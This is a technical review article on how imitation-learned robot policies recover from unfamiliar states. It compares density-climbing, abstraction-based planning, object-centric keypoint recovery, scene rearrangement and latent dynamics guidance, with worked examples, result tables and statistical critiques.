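To get a feel for the difference, let $\sigma$ be 2 cm and choose $\eta$ so that, in both versions, the arm moves at 5 cm per second when it is 2 cm from the centre. With the recovery policy acting alone, the time the arm needs to come back within 2 cm is:

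| Starting distance | Slope of the density, relative to 2 cm | Time, climbing the density | Time, climbing the log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 1/2.2 | 0.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 6 cm | 1/18 | 3 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 8 cm | 1/450 | 53 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 cm | 1/33,000 | 48 minutes | 0.6 seconds |

Raising $\eta$ doesn't solve this. A value large enough to move the arm briskly at 10 cm would demand absurd speeds at 2 cm.

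The arm's behaviour far from the data depends on which versions of the blend and recovery movement formulas the software used. If both are as printed, the base policy stays in control almost entirely. If only the blend uses the log-density, the base policy's weight and the recovery movement both drop to nearly zero, so the arm almost stops. The arm returns promptly from any distance only if both formulas use the log-density. In the experiments, the arm returned after being displaced, so either the software used the log-density in both formulas or the displacements were small compared with the spread of the fitted curves.

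The gradient of the log-density is the density's gradient divided by the density, so the two gradients point in the same direction. A programmer can keep that direction and choose the speed separately. Some limit on speed is sensible anyway, because the log-density's slope has no upper bound.

The direction can also be poor, because far from the data the widest bell curve in a mixture dominates, even if a narrower one is much closer. Suppose the gripper is between two equally weighted curves, 8 cm from the centre of one with a standard deviation of 1 cm and 20 cm from the centre of one with a standard deviation of 4 cm. It is eight standard deviations from the near curve but only five from the far one, so it heads for the far one, along a path that may not be near any demonstration.

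### Tests on a real arm

All the experiments used an ABB YuMi robot with a fixed camera in front of it. In the main task, the robot had to pick up a small plastic cylinder and drop it into a larger one. The small cylinder started at a random position in one half of the table, and the larger one stayed in the same place in the other half. The team recorded 120 demonstrations with 5,526 steps in total, an average of under five seconds each. The base policy was an image network with a small output network on top, trained with squared-error loss to predict one action from one image.

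| Test | Grasped, cloning alone | Grasped, with recovery | Completed, cloning alone | Completed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and drop | 25% | 70% | 25% | 55% |
| Pick and drop, shifted training actions | 0% | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick and drop, gripper displaced at the start | 30% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| Pushing | – | – | 20% | 25% |

In the ordinary pick-and-drop test, nobody disturbed the robot and the small cylinder started in the same half of the table as in the demonstrations, but the cloned policy still completed only a quarter of its runs. Adding recovery improved on this, which Reichlin and colleagues attribute to the arm correcting its position after each mistake that would have taken it away from the demonstrations.

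The cloned policy completed 5 of its 20 trials, and the policy with recovery completed 11 of 20. If recovery made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide in about 11% of such experiments (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts). The evidence on grasping is stronger. The cloned policy grasped the cylinder in 5 trials and the policy with recovery in 14, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. Three of the 14 runs that grasped the cylinder with recovery then failed to drop it into the target, while the cloned policy completed every run in which it grasped the cylinder.

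For the shifted-action test, the team retrained the base policy on the same demonstrations after pairing each image with the action from a neighbouring step. This imitates a delay of a tenth of a second between the camera and the arm. The resulting policy never completed the task alone, but it completed the task half the time with recovery. The density estimate uses only the images from the demonstrations, and the encoder uses separate recordings, so the shifted actions should not have affected either.

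This result suggests that the recovery policy does more than return the arm to where the base policy can work, since the base policy alone never finished a run in this test. Because the density depends on where the cylinder stands, climbing it probably guides the gripper along much of the route to the cylinder. The base policy still has to open and close the gripper, because the recovery policy outputs only a displacement.

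In the clearest test of recovery, the team moved the gripper in a random direction at the start of the task. They put the cylinder where the cloned policy could normally succeed, so the displacement probably caused most failures. Completion rose from 10% to 70%, and the gripper reached and grasped the cylinder every time. Each version had only ten trials, but chance alone would produce such a gap in about 2% of experiments. The easier cylinder positions may explain why the robot did better here than in the undisturbed test. The team always displaced the gripper at the start, while it was empty, so the test doesn't cover an arm bumped while carrying an object.

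The team also tested the method on a different task in the same scene, in which the robot had to insert the tip of its closed gripper into the small cylinder and push it to the larger one. They collected 60 new demonstrations and retrained the base policy and the density, but kept the old encoder. The success rate was 20% without recovery and 25% with recovery, which they present as evidence that the encoder carries over between tasks. The percentages are consistent with 20 trials, in which case the improvement is one extra successful run, too little to show that recovery helped.

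One possible reason is that the gripper stays closed throughout the pushing task, so its state no longer shows whether the robot is approaching the cylinder or pushing it. If the tip misses the cylinder and continues towards the target, the gripper is still on a path that the demonstrations cover. The density is high there, so the recovery policy does not correct the miss.

The fixed target limits what these experiments can show. The encoder can be reused only while the other objects in the scene stay in place, so moving the target might disturb the encoder's codes as well as the task. Because the code also leaves out the position of the object being handled, the method can bring back a displaced arm but not a displaced object. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (2024) borrows this work's idea of climbing back to the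 data and applies it to the objects instead of the arm.

In all the movements, the gripper changed position but kept the same orientation. The result of rotations in three dimensions can depend on their order. If you turn a book a quarter-turn about one axis and then a quarter-turn about another, it ends up facing a different way than if you reverse the order. The rule $z+a$ cannot represent this, because addition gives the same result in either order. A task such as pouring would need a different latent space, which the paper suggests building with the mathematics of rotation groups. The paper also leaves smoother recovery movements to future work.

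### Earlier ways of finding a route back

Other researchers had already trained robots to return to the region of their demonstrations. *Learnt skill manifolds for robot control* fits a manifold to examples of a movement and uses it to plan paths, including after a disturbance. The method in *Learning task manifolds for constrained object manipulation* (Li, Tahara and Billard, 2018), which Reichlin and colleagues describe as similar to their own, learns the *tangent space* of the task's manifold at each point, meaning the directions in which the robot can move without leaving the manifold.

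A robot wiping a table can slide its sponge in two directions, but moving it up or down takes it off the surface. A planner that knows the two allowed directions can plan the whole movement. If something knocks the sponge into the air, the robot *projects* the sponge's position onto the surface (finds the corresponding point there) and plans a path to that point.

Li and colleagues train the projection on perturbed points. In the wiping example, a training pair could be a position 3 cm above the table and the position directly below it. Such pairs are easy to make when a state is a short list of coordinates, because a program can add a random displacement to each recorded point. Pairs of images are harder to make, because adding numbers to a photograph's pixels doesn't produce the view from a displaced arm.

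The equivariant encoder doesn't need perturbed pairs, but it still needs data beyond the demonstrations. The 1,741 extra steps also show the arm in places where the task would not take it. Because these steps are specific to the scene rather than to one task, the robot needs them only once for several tasks in the same place.

Projection is still in use. *GOMP* (2025) learns a task manifold from expert demonstrations and projects a cloned policy's movements onto it. The method is meant for tasks where the object can shift in the gripper's grasp. Projection removes error that points away from the manifold but leaves error along it, so a robot pressing a sponge correctly against the table could still wipe the wrong corner.

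A projection or a gradient gives a direction, but the direct way back may be blocked. In *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations*, Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan (2021) introduce RECO, which instead plans a complete route in simple simulated worlds. Their main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to one of four destinations. The state consists of the taxi's column and row, the passenger's location and the destination.

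Suppose the taxi is a few squares off the route the expert demonstrated for this trip. No demonstration covers this exact state, but one for a different passenger and destination passed through the same square, and driving west from there has the same effect whoever is waiting. RECO uses this through *abstraction*, which here means ignoring parts of the state. If it ignores the passenger's location (four places, or inside the taxi) and the destination (four places), each demonstrated move counts as known for all 5 × 4 = 20 combinations.

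RECO builds a small simulator from these multiplied moves and computes a policy for it with a standard planning algorithm. The simulator gives a reward of 1 for reaching a state that the expert visited and no other reward. This reward shrinks by 5% for every step taken to get there, so a state three moves from the demonstrations has a value of 0.95³, or about 0.86. The best policy therefore takes the shortest known route back, and the imitation policy then resumes the trip. If a state has a value of zero, the data contain no route back, and the taxi asks a human for the next action. Density climbing has no comparable check, since the gradient can point toward a denser region even if the arm can't reach it.

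In a deterministic world, RECO guarantees a return from every state with a value above zero, provided the actions it uses have the same effect whatever the ignored parts of the state are. The passenger can therefore be ignored, but the taxi's row can't, because a wall may block the way east in one row and not in the next. A planner that knew only the column would sometimes drive into a wall. RECO relies on a person who understands the problem to choose suitable abstractions. It can also compute policies for several abstractions and, in each state, use the most detailed one that still offers a route back.

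The equivariant encoder makes the same kind of abstraction. It keeps the gripper's position and discards the object's, on the assumption that a command moves the arm the same distance wherever the object is. This assumption holds in free space but fails once the arm hits something.

Cloning often left gaps in the taxi world, even though it has only 500 states. After 150 demonstrations, an agent that only imitated needed help in 60% of its test runs. RECO, choosing among abstractions, came close to the expert's performance after about 80 demonstrations and almost never asked for help. An earlier workshop version of the paper used a ten-by-ten grid with 3,600 states, where RECO asked for help in fewer than 10% of runs and plain imitation in more than 60%. On the smaller grid, an agent that copied the expert's action from the nearest demonstrated square did very badly, since the right action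 in one square may be wrong in the next, particularly if there is a wall between them.

Ponnambalam and colleagues also adapted RECO to a continuous world, in which an agent steers around walls to one of four goals. Copying each move across all combinations is impossible there, so a neural network learns to predict how the agent's position and motion will change. The simulator leaves everything else fixed. Reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) then finds the recovery policy entirely inside the simulator. If reinforcement learning finds no route from a state, the agent falls back on the imitation policy.

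In this test, the expert always started on the same side of the map as the goal, which left parts of the map without demonstrations. Once it had enough data, RECO collected more reward than imitation alone, although both fell short of the expert. When the expert could start anywhere, imitation alone performed nearly as well as the expert after about 1,000 demonstrations, and RECO no longer had a noticeable advantage.

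## Returning objects, not only the arm, to familiar positions

Reichlin and colleagues' recovery policy returns only the arm to familiar positions, so it can't help when the cup is in a far corner of the table that no demonstration covers.

Gao, Li and Figueroa developed Object-Centric Recovery (OCR) in *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*. The robot pushes or carries the displaced object back to the area the demonstrations cover, and then the base policy does the task. OCR needs no demonstrations beyond those used to train the base policy, but it requires a model of the object's shape and assumes the object is rigid.

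### From a camera image to a direction

OCR starts by estimating the object's *pose*, which is its position and orientation. On the real robot, an existing program (Grounded-SAM) marked which pixels belonged to the object, and another (FoundationPose) estimated the pose.

The method then attaches several imaginary points, or *keypoints*, to the object. If the object has orientation $R$ and position $x$, a keypoint at $p_k$ in the object's own coordinates is at

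$$\rho_k = R\,p_k + x$$

on the table. Take a keypoint 4 cm in front of the cup's centre. When the cup stands at (30, 20), in centimetres, and faces along the first axis, the keypoint is at (34, 20). After a quarter-turn anticlockwise it is at (30, 24). A turn of the cup therefore appears as a movement in centimetres, and the density estimate doesn't have to combine centimetres with degrees.

For each keypoint, OCR fits a separate mixture of Gaussians to all the places that keypoint occupied, at every step of every demonstration. While the robot runs, the method computes the gradient $g_k$ of each density at the keypoint's current place. This gradient almost vanishes far from the data, as it does in the arm-centred method, so OCR keeps its direction and replaces its length:

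$$v_k = e^{(\psi-\lVert g_k\rVert)/\kappa}\;\frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert},$$

where $\psi$ and $\kappa$ are adjustable settings. A small gradient now gives a long vector. With a single bell curve, and $\kappa$ set to half the steepest gradient, the planned speed is 14% of its maximum at one standard deviation from the centre, 41% at two and 90% at three. It then levels off, so even a very distant object gets a reasonable speed. The gradient is also close to zero near the top of a bell curve, where the formula again gives almost full speed. This does little harm if the base policy takes over before the object gets there.

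OCR averages the vectors $v_k$ and applies the average $v$ to every keypoint, so the planned path moves the object without rotating it. If a cup is in the right place but faces the wrong way, the vectors at opposite keypoints can cancel, and the plan does not move the cup. Gao and colleagues randomised the objects' starting orientations, so this problem probably came up rarely in their tests.

As with the arm, the density is higher where the demonstrations are slow. For an object, these places include its starting position, where it sits while the arm approaches, and, in a pushing task, probably the area around the target, where the final adjustments happen. Moving an object toward higher density may therefore bring it part of the way to its goal.

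### From the object's path to arm commands

The vector $v$ gives a short path for the object. At step $t$ of a plan with $L$ steps, keypoint $k$ should be at

$$\rho_k + \max(0,\,t-\Delta)\,\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\Delta$ is a delay. The delay is necessary because the cup can't move until the gripper reaches it. It should be zero when the gripper is within some minimum distance of the object and rise steadily to $L$ at a maximum distance. If the plan has 16 steps and the two distances are 5 cm and 25 cm, a gripper 10 cm away gets a delay of 4 steps.

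The published formula for the delay is reversed. It gives the longest delay when the gripper is already at the object, so the plan would never move the object once the gripper arrived. The robots in the experiments did move objects, so the software presumably used the intended formula.

The *keypoint inverse policy*, a network, converts the planned path into arm commands. Gao and colleagues train it on the original demonstrations, cut into windows of $L$ steps. For each window, it learns to predict the person's commands from the keypoints' movement and the state of the arm at the start. This is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the network learns which commands went with a given movement of the object.

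The average density of the keypoints determines whether the base policy or the inverse policy acts. The two are never blended, and the robot carries out a whole sequence of actions before it checks the density again.

### Why the object's own frame helps

Gao and colleagues rewrite each training window in the object's own *frame*, a set of axes fixed to where the object is at the start of the window. If the inverse policy used table coordinates instead, the far corner would be as unfamiliar to it as to the base policy.

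Suppose that in one demonstration the cup stands at (20, 10), facing along the first axis. The gripper is 5 cm behind it, at (15, 10), and pushes it forward 1 cm per step. In the cup's frame, the gripper is at (−5, 0) and the command is (1, 0). If the cup is instead at (60, 40), where no demonstration put it, and turned 90° anticlockwise, a gripper at (60, 35) is again at (−5, 0) in the cup's frame. If the plan is to push the cup forward, the network receives an input it saw in training and should output (1, 0). In table coordinates, this command is (0, 1), which pushes the cup in the direction it now faces.

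This is another case of equivariance. If $T$ is any shift of the scene along the table, or any turn about a vertical axis, the policy satisfies

$$\pi(Ts)=T\,\pi(s).$$

The encoder of Reichlin and colleagues had to learn its symmetry from extra recordings, while OCR gets it from the change of coordinates, without training. The demonstrations contain no information about the far corner, so the robot's behavior there depends on the assumption that pushing and grasping work the same way everywhere on the table.

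That assumption is good on a flat, uniform table with nothing in the way. It fails where the cup stands against a wall, beside another object or at the limit of the arm's reach. It also fails when the cup is tipped over, because the direction of gravity doesn't rotate with the cup. The change of frame handles new positions on the table, but the gripper's position relative to the cup still has to resemble the demonstrations. If the gripper was never more than 40 cm from the cup in training and is now 70 cm away, the network's input is new in any frame. Gao and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the policy can produce useful actions wherever the object and gripper are, as long as the object's pose is available.

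### Results outside the demonstrated region

Gao and colleagues tested OCR on two simulated tasks and one real one, using an image-based diffusion policy as the base. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and all 100 demonstrations started with the block on the left half of the screen. In Square, it places a square nut on a peg, and all 200 demonstrations started with the nut on the right side of the table. In the real task, a Franka arm puts a bottle on a raised plate, with 115 demonstrations from one part of the table. For tests outside the training region, the researchers placed the object where no demonstrations had started.

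| Task | Base policy, inside the region | Base policy, outside | With OCR, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Square | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| Bottle (real) | 60% | 0% | 70% |

In Push-T, the base policy's few successes outside the region were mostly accidents. With OCR, the gripper circled the T-shaped block to get behind it, as it had in the demonstrations, and then pushed the block back across the line. In Square, the base policy moved the gripper towards the nut but never reached it.

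The paper's headline improvement of 77.7% over the base policy is a difference in percentage points. The average success rate outside the region rose from 3.3% to 81.0%.

The bottle task succeeded more often from outside the region with OCR than from inside the region without OCR, and the paper calls this difference significant. However, it gives a trial count only for Push-T, which had 30. Even with 30 trials in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 60% and 70% more than half the time. The paper's explanation is plausible: OCR leaves objects where the demonstrations are densest and the base policy works best. But the paper reports no runs with OCR from starting positions inside the region, which could have tested this explanation and shown how often OCR intervenes when the base policy would have succeeded alone.

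### Training on the robot's own recoveries

OCR can also produce training data without a person. In the two simulated tasks, Gao and colleagues started the robot from 100 positions outside the region, let OCR bring the object back, and recorded the images and actions until the density reached the threshold. They then continued training the base policy on these recordings and the original demonstrations.

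The retrained policy, working without OCR, succeeded outside the region in 80% of Push-T runs and 76% of Square runs. These rates are 13 and 4 points lower than with OCR, but far above the original 10% and 0%. Inside the region, its success rate rose from 90% to 97% in Push-T and stayed at 87% in Square.

The retrained policy works from images, so it no longer needs the pose estimator or the object model while it runs. In effect, OCR turned the symmetry of the table into ordinary examples that an image network could copy. The experiment has no control in which the base policy trained for longer. Longer training might explain some of the gain inside the region, but it could hardly explain the gain outside. A comparison with 100 human demonstrations from the same positions would have shown how good the robot's own examples were.

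### How far the comparison goes

Gao and colleagues compare OCR only with the unaided base policy, saying they knew of no other object-centred recovery method for image-based policies. But OCR has a pose estimate and a model of the object, while the base policy has only images and the arm's own readings, so part of the improvement may come from this extra information. A fairer test would also include a task policy that receives the object's pose, preferably in relative coordinates.

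Such a policy might not need to return the object. *FOCI Policy* (2026) describes a policy that predicts where objects should go relative to one another and can learn from only one or five demonstrations. It outperformed the object-centred and action-centred policies in the comparison, particularly on tasks that need precision. It still needed object models to estimate poses in simulation, so it does not solve the perception problem.

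Another option is to train an image policy that extrapolates better. In one test in *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026), a robot had to put a mug on a plate, and only the plate was in new positions. An ordinary flow policy often failed to grasp the mug, even though the mug was where it had been in training. The paper's policy succeeded more often and with the plate farther from its training positions, but it still failed more often as that distance grew. Moving the plate back to a familiar position would avoid this extrapolation, if the robot can move the plate and the task allows it.

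OCR's dependence on pose estimates could be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. A wrong estimate could make a well-placed cup look displaced, or cause the robot to move a displaced cup in the wrong direction. The gripper often hides part of the object it is holding. *Robust 6-DoF Object Pose Tracking with Built-In Recovery under Occlusions* (2026) reports that FoundationPose and three other trackers lost objects during fast movements and when something blocked the view. The paper's own tracker was in recovery mode for about 15% of frames in the recordings with blocked views.

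The experiments also tested only one kind of unfamiliar state, in which the object started in a new part of the workspace. The team did not change the lighting, substitute a new object, or move an object during a run. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) did test movement during a run, abruptly shifting the targets out of the demonstrated zone. The OCR team acknowledges that the density of object positions is at best a stand-in for how familiar the images are to the base policy. If a cup stands in a familiar place under dim light, OCR computes a high density and lets the base policy act.

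### Rearranging a scene without object models

*Prepare Before You Act* (Dai, Keyser and Losey, 2025) presents ReSET, a method that also moves objects first but does not need their poses. ReSET learns from videos of people tidying a scene by hand, for example by moving a box away from a cup. One network predicts how points on the objects should move. Another, trained on recordings of a person operating the robot in free play, converts this prediction into one of three movements: pick and place, push or pull, or rotate. ReSET can therefore turn an object deliberately, which OCR's planned path cannot do. In one case, it rotated a screwdriver before picking it up.

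Dai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to move objects first. For a linear policy, the gap between its error on new states and its error on the training data has an upper bound proportional to

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the states from which the policy starts. If moving the cup first reduces the spread of its positions from 20 cm to 5 cm in every direction, the bound falls to a quarter. Getting the same reduction from data alone would take 16 times as many demonstrations. But a small spread is not enough. A robot could move every cup to the same spot behind a box, which would make the spread tiny and leave the cup hidden from the camera.

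ReSET uses a score to determine when to stop rearranging objects. The score is trained on the human videos, and the training treats later frames as more ready. Because the training uses no information about the base policy, the score reflects when people stopped tidying, which may be earlier or later than the base policy needs.

On four real tasks, with 15 test scenes each, ReSET succeeded more often than a diffusion policy, a large vision-language-action model and a method that adds simulated recovery data. ReSET used 20 demonstrations per task, about 10 minutes of human video for the task and 20 minutes of robot play. The diffusion policy needed at least 70 demonstrations per task to match its success rate. Dai and colleagues name OCR as one of the two methods closest to ReSET but did not test against it.

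### Cloth, rope and objects with moving parts

A single pose can't describe a crumpled shirt, and the shirt's shape can matter more than its position. In *FabricBench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six policies to flatten simulated T-shirts that started with one sleeve corner folded in. The policies succeeded in 70% to 92% of runs from that shape. When the shirts started with deep random folds at all four corners, success fell to between 6% and 14%, although the range of positions on the table was the same. In a separate folding task, the policies rarely recovered once a fold had gone wrong.

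Onishi, Takizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-assisted Bottleneck Transition Toward Robust and Data-efficient Deformable Object Manipulation*, consider OCR unworkable for rope and cloth because precise models are hard to obtain and folds hide much of the object. Their system, ExBot, still brings the object to a standard starting state. Knot tying starts with each gripper holding one end of the rope, and folding starts with the grippers holding two adjacent corners of the cloth.

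A program looks for the ends of the rope or the corners of the cloth in the image, and a vision-language model checks whether it has marked them correctly. If so, the grippers grasp the object at those points. Otherwise, the robot changes the object's shape and the program searches again. To change the shape, the robot lifts the rope by the point nearest the camera, or picks up the cloth at its two outermost points and drops it so that it opens out.

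The team threw a folded rope and a crumpled cloth onto the table 30 times each. ExBot reached the standard state in 23 trials with each, then completed 18 knots and 16 folds. The other trials that reached this state failed because small errors built up as the material twisted or caught on the table.

A single policy meant to do the whole task from the thrown state failed all 60 of its trials. This comparison may not be very informative, because the paper describes the demonstrations as starting with the rope or cloth already in the grippers. If the single policy trained only on those, it had no examples of picking anything up. The team designed ExBot's lifting and grasping movements by hand, whereas OCR learns its recovery movements from demonstrations.

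A robot can also continue from a displaced state without returning to an earlier one. *Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2026) tests this by having a person move a towel halfway through a fold, so that the robot has to continue from there. This method again requires a model, and the team had to adjust the simulated mass, stiffness and friction for each garment.

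No comparable recovery method seems to have appeared for articulated objects, such as doors and drawers. Keypoints on each moving part would be a natural extension, but they would show only where the parts are. *AdaManip* (2025), which offers simulated environments with nine categories of articulated objects, argues that robots often have to learn how a mechanism works by trial and error because they can't tell from its appearance. A locked door and an unlocked one can have identical keypoints, so a density fitted to those keypoints would give both the same familiarity score.

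## Predicting which actions lead back

Suppose the cup stands 10 cm too far to the right and the gripper is on its left. The density gradient for the cup points left, but moving the gripper left only takes it away from the cup. To push the cup back, the gripper first has to go round to the cup's right side. A direction in state space describes where things should go, but an arm that can only push, grasp and lift often can't move them there directly.

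Gao and colleagues' OCR dealt with this by imitating how demonstrators moved the object, which required knowing the object's pose and shape. A more general tool is a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next states from the current state and a candidate action. The robot can use it to estimate where many actions would lead before taking any of them, then choose one whose predicted outcome resembles the demonstrations.

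### Searching among candidate plans

Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, built a planner of this kind called POIR. At every step it generates 4,000 candidate plans, each five actions long. Each action in a plan is what a cloned policy would do in the predicted state, plus some random noise. In the version that did best, a plan's score is

$$R=-\sum_{h=1}^{5}\min_{s_e\in D}\lVert \hat s_h-s_e\rVert ,$$

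where $\hat s_h$ is the predicted state after $h$ actions and $s_e$ runs over all the demonstrated states. The robot carries out the first action of the highest-scoring plan, observes the result and plans again. There is no threshold and no hand-over, because the planner is always running. It makes little difference while the cloned policy stays close to the demonstrations.

Suppose the robot is at a distance of 4 from the nearest demonstrated state. A plan that keeps it at that distance for five actions scores −20. A detour with distances of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 scores −17, so the planner accepts the initial increase. But a detour that left the robot at a distance of 5 after each of the five actions would score −25, and the planner would reject it even if three more actions would have brought the robot back to a demonstrated state.

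The score also doesn't measure progress on the task. A robot that stays in a demonstrated starting position gets the best possible score of zero, so the cloned policy has to move the task forward. When Cideron and colleagues removed that policy and let the planner search without its suggestions, the success rate was 0% in every experiment, probably also because it is hard to find good plans for a seven-jointed arm by random search.

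They tested POIR in simulation on lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin and placing a square nut on a rod. Each task had 200 demonstrations from one operator, and the state was a list of 10 to 14 numbers. They made the tests unfamiliar by widening the spread of the arm's starting positions. On the can task, POIR and the cloned policy (an average of 27 networks) did about equally well with the usual spread, but POIR's success rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher with five times that spread. Its dynamics models were trained only on the demonstrations, so they must have extrapolated well enough to be useful.

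The robot then practised in the altered environment for 500,000 steps. The team used the new data to improve the dynamics models, without rewards or human corrections. At twenty times the usual spread, POIR was now about 50 points ahead of the cloned policy on the cube and can tasks. With random noise in the robot's actions, it also led by 25 to 35 points on the can task and by almost 15 on the nut task, where it had no lead without noise.

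The nearest-state version makes five decisions a second on a specialised processor, so 500,000 steps of practice on a real robot would take about 28 hours. Cideron and colleagues did not test POIR on a physical robot or with camera images.

POIR also retried failed grasps, whereas the cloned policy would miss an object and carry on as if it were holding it. This is probably because POIR's state includes the object's position. When the gripper is raised but the can is still on the table, the state is far from any in the demonstrations, and lowering the gripper to the can reduces that distance. Reichlin and colleagues' density ignores the object's current position, so it would not reflect the missed grasp.

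### Steering a policy that works from images

Sun and Song's Latent Policy Barrier uses camera images and replaces POIR's random search with a gradient. It is named after control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a set of safe states. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* had already adapted these functions to keep image-based controllers near safe demonstrations.

The base policy is a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. Sun and Song freeze its image encoder $h$, which produces the code $z$, and train a dynamics model $d$ to predict the code that the robot will observe after a sequence of $T$ actions, $A_t$. Training minimises

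$$\lVert h(o_{t+T})-d(z_t,A_t)\rVert^2 .$$

If training could also change the encoder, it could reduce this error to zero by giving every image the same code, which would make the predictions useless. Another advantage of sharing the encoder with the policy is that the distances used to steer the robot are measured in the same codes the policy uses to choose its actions.

The demonstrations alone are poor training data for the dynamics model because they show only what happens when an expert acts well. Sun and Song therefore save copies of the base policy, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during its training. They then record complete runs, or *rollouts*, of each one. The robot wanders widely under early checkpoints and makes smaller mistakes, close to the task, under later ones. For the simulated task Transport, in which two arms pass a hammer between them, they recorded 30 rollouts from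 each of five checkpoints. The dynamics model learns from both failed and successful runs, so nobody has to label them.

If the current observation's score $\delta$, its squared distance from the nearest demonstrated code, exceeds a threshold, the method changes how the base policy produces its next actions. With $k$ denoising steps left, the policy estimates the noise $\epsilon$ in the unfinished actions $A^k$ and removes a little of it:

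$$A^{k-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(A^k-\frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon\right)+\text{fresh noise},$$

where $\alpha_k$ and $\bar\alpha_k$ are fixed numbers that determine how much noise to remove. *Guided denoising* replaces the estimate $\epsilon$ with

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon+\eta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla_{A^k}\,\delta\big(d(z_t,A^k)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the guidance. The paper prints a minus sign in front of $\eta$, but with the update above, this would steer the robot towards unfamiliar states, so the software presumably did the opposite.

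Substituting the second formula into the first cancels the square root of $1-\bar\alpha_k$. What remains is an extra shift of

$$-\,\eta\,\frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\,\nabla_{A^k}\delta ,$$

a small step downhill on the predicted score. If $\alpha_k$ is 0.99, $\eta$ is 0.2 and the gradient for one number in the action is 5, that number falls by about 0.01. The base policy's own denoising continues at the same time and pulls the actions towards ones it considers plausible.

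The gradient converts the desired change in the code into a change in the motor commands. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_A\delta = 2J^{\top}(\hat z-z^{\text{NN}}),$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted code, $z^{\text{NN}}$ is its nearest demonstrated code, and $J$ records how much each number in the predicted code would change with each number in the actions. If the room is dark, the desired change may be a brighter image. No arm movement turns on the light, so an accurate model would have values near zero in that part of $J$, and the darkness would have little influence on the commands.

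### One control cycle

In a typical cycle on Transport, the robot encodes its latest observation and finds the nearest code from any demonstration. If the score is below the threshold of 2.8, the base policy produces its actions as usual. If the arms are drifting apart and the score is, say, 3.5, the policy still begins by drawing random noise for the next 32 actions and running 90 ordinary denoising steps.

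The method applies guidance only in the last ten steps, when the actions have begun to take shape and the model's predictions are more reliable. (The paper's pseudocode appears to specify the first steps instead, but the text clearly specifies the last ten.) At each of these steps, the dynamics model predicts the code at the end of the 32 actions. The method then finds the demonstrated code nearest to that prediction and uses the gradient to adjust all 32 actions. The robot carries out the first 15 actions and then encodes a new observation.

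The method uses predictions only to choose a correction. Intervention depends on the current observation, so guidance starts only after the robot has drifted. The dynamics model predicts only the end of the sequence, so a plan that knocks the hammer against something on the way could still score well if its predicted ending looked familiar.

### Results with few demonstrations

For Transport and three other simulated tasks, Sun and Song kept only a fifth of the available demonstrations, which left about 40 per task. For Libero-10, a set of ten tasks with written instructions, they used all 50 demonstrations per task. They also tried retraining the base policy on the demonstrations plus either all of the same rollouts or only the successful ones.

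| Task | Demonstrations only | With all rollouts | With successful rollouts | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 60% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 47% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 50% | 71% | 75% |

Copying every rollout made the policy worse on every task, since many contained mistakes. The dynamics model could learn from the same mistakes because it only has to predict their consequences.

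Retraining on successful rollouts came much closer to matching Latent Policy Barrier, tying with it on Square and scoring within six points of it on Transport, Push-T and Libero-10. Each figure averages three checkpoints tested from 50 starting conditions. If these were 150 independent runs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 79% and 85% about one time in six. Latent Policy Barrier never scored lower than retraining, which is some evidence of an advantage, but its improvement over the unaided base policy is better established. Retraining, however, requires a person or program to identify the successful runs.

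Sun and Song also added random noise to the robot's actions on Transport, with a probability of up to 40% at each step. Latent Policy Barrier had the highest success rate at every noise level, and its success rate fell the least as the noise became more frequent.

On Tool Hang, where the robot has to insert a hook into a base, performance rose with the number of rollouts and levelled off at around 300, in tests ranging from none to 500. Retraining on the successful rollouts barely helped. Steering helped most when the base policy was trained on up to 60% of the demonstrations, and helped less as that share approached the full set.

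### A camera that can't see the cup

The real-world cup task gives the clearest example of recovery. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to turn a cup so that its handle faced right, pick it up and put it on a saucer. The base policy was a published policy trained on 1,447 demonstrations in many environments. In half the tests, the arm started with neither the cup nor the saucer in view, and Sun and Song note that sometimes even the table was out of view.

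Even when a robot has learned that the image should contain a cup, it still has to predict which movement will bring the cup into view. The dynamics model had learned how movements change the view, and following its gradient tilted the camera down until the objects appeared. The base policy could then finish the task. In the example shown of the base policy acting alone, the arm kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. Over 20 trials per condition, steering did substantially better than the base policy alone when the objects started out of view, and about equally well when they were visible from the beginning.

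The second real task was to thread a belt round two pulleys. All 200 demonstrations began with the arm in the same pose, and the position of the board holding the pulleys varied only slightly. The tests varied both the arm's starting pose and the board's position. Success rose from 55% (22 of 40 runs) to 75% (30 of 40). By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. Both versions faced the same starting conditions, so comparing matched pairs of runs might give stronger evidence, but the paper reports only the totals.

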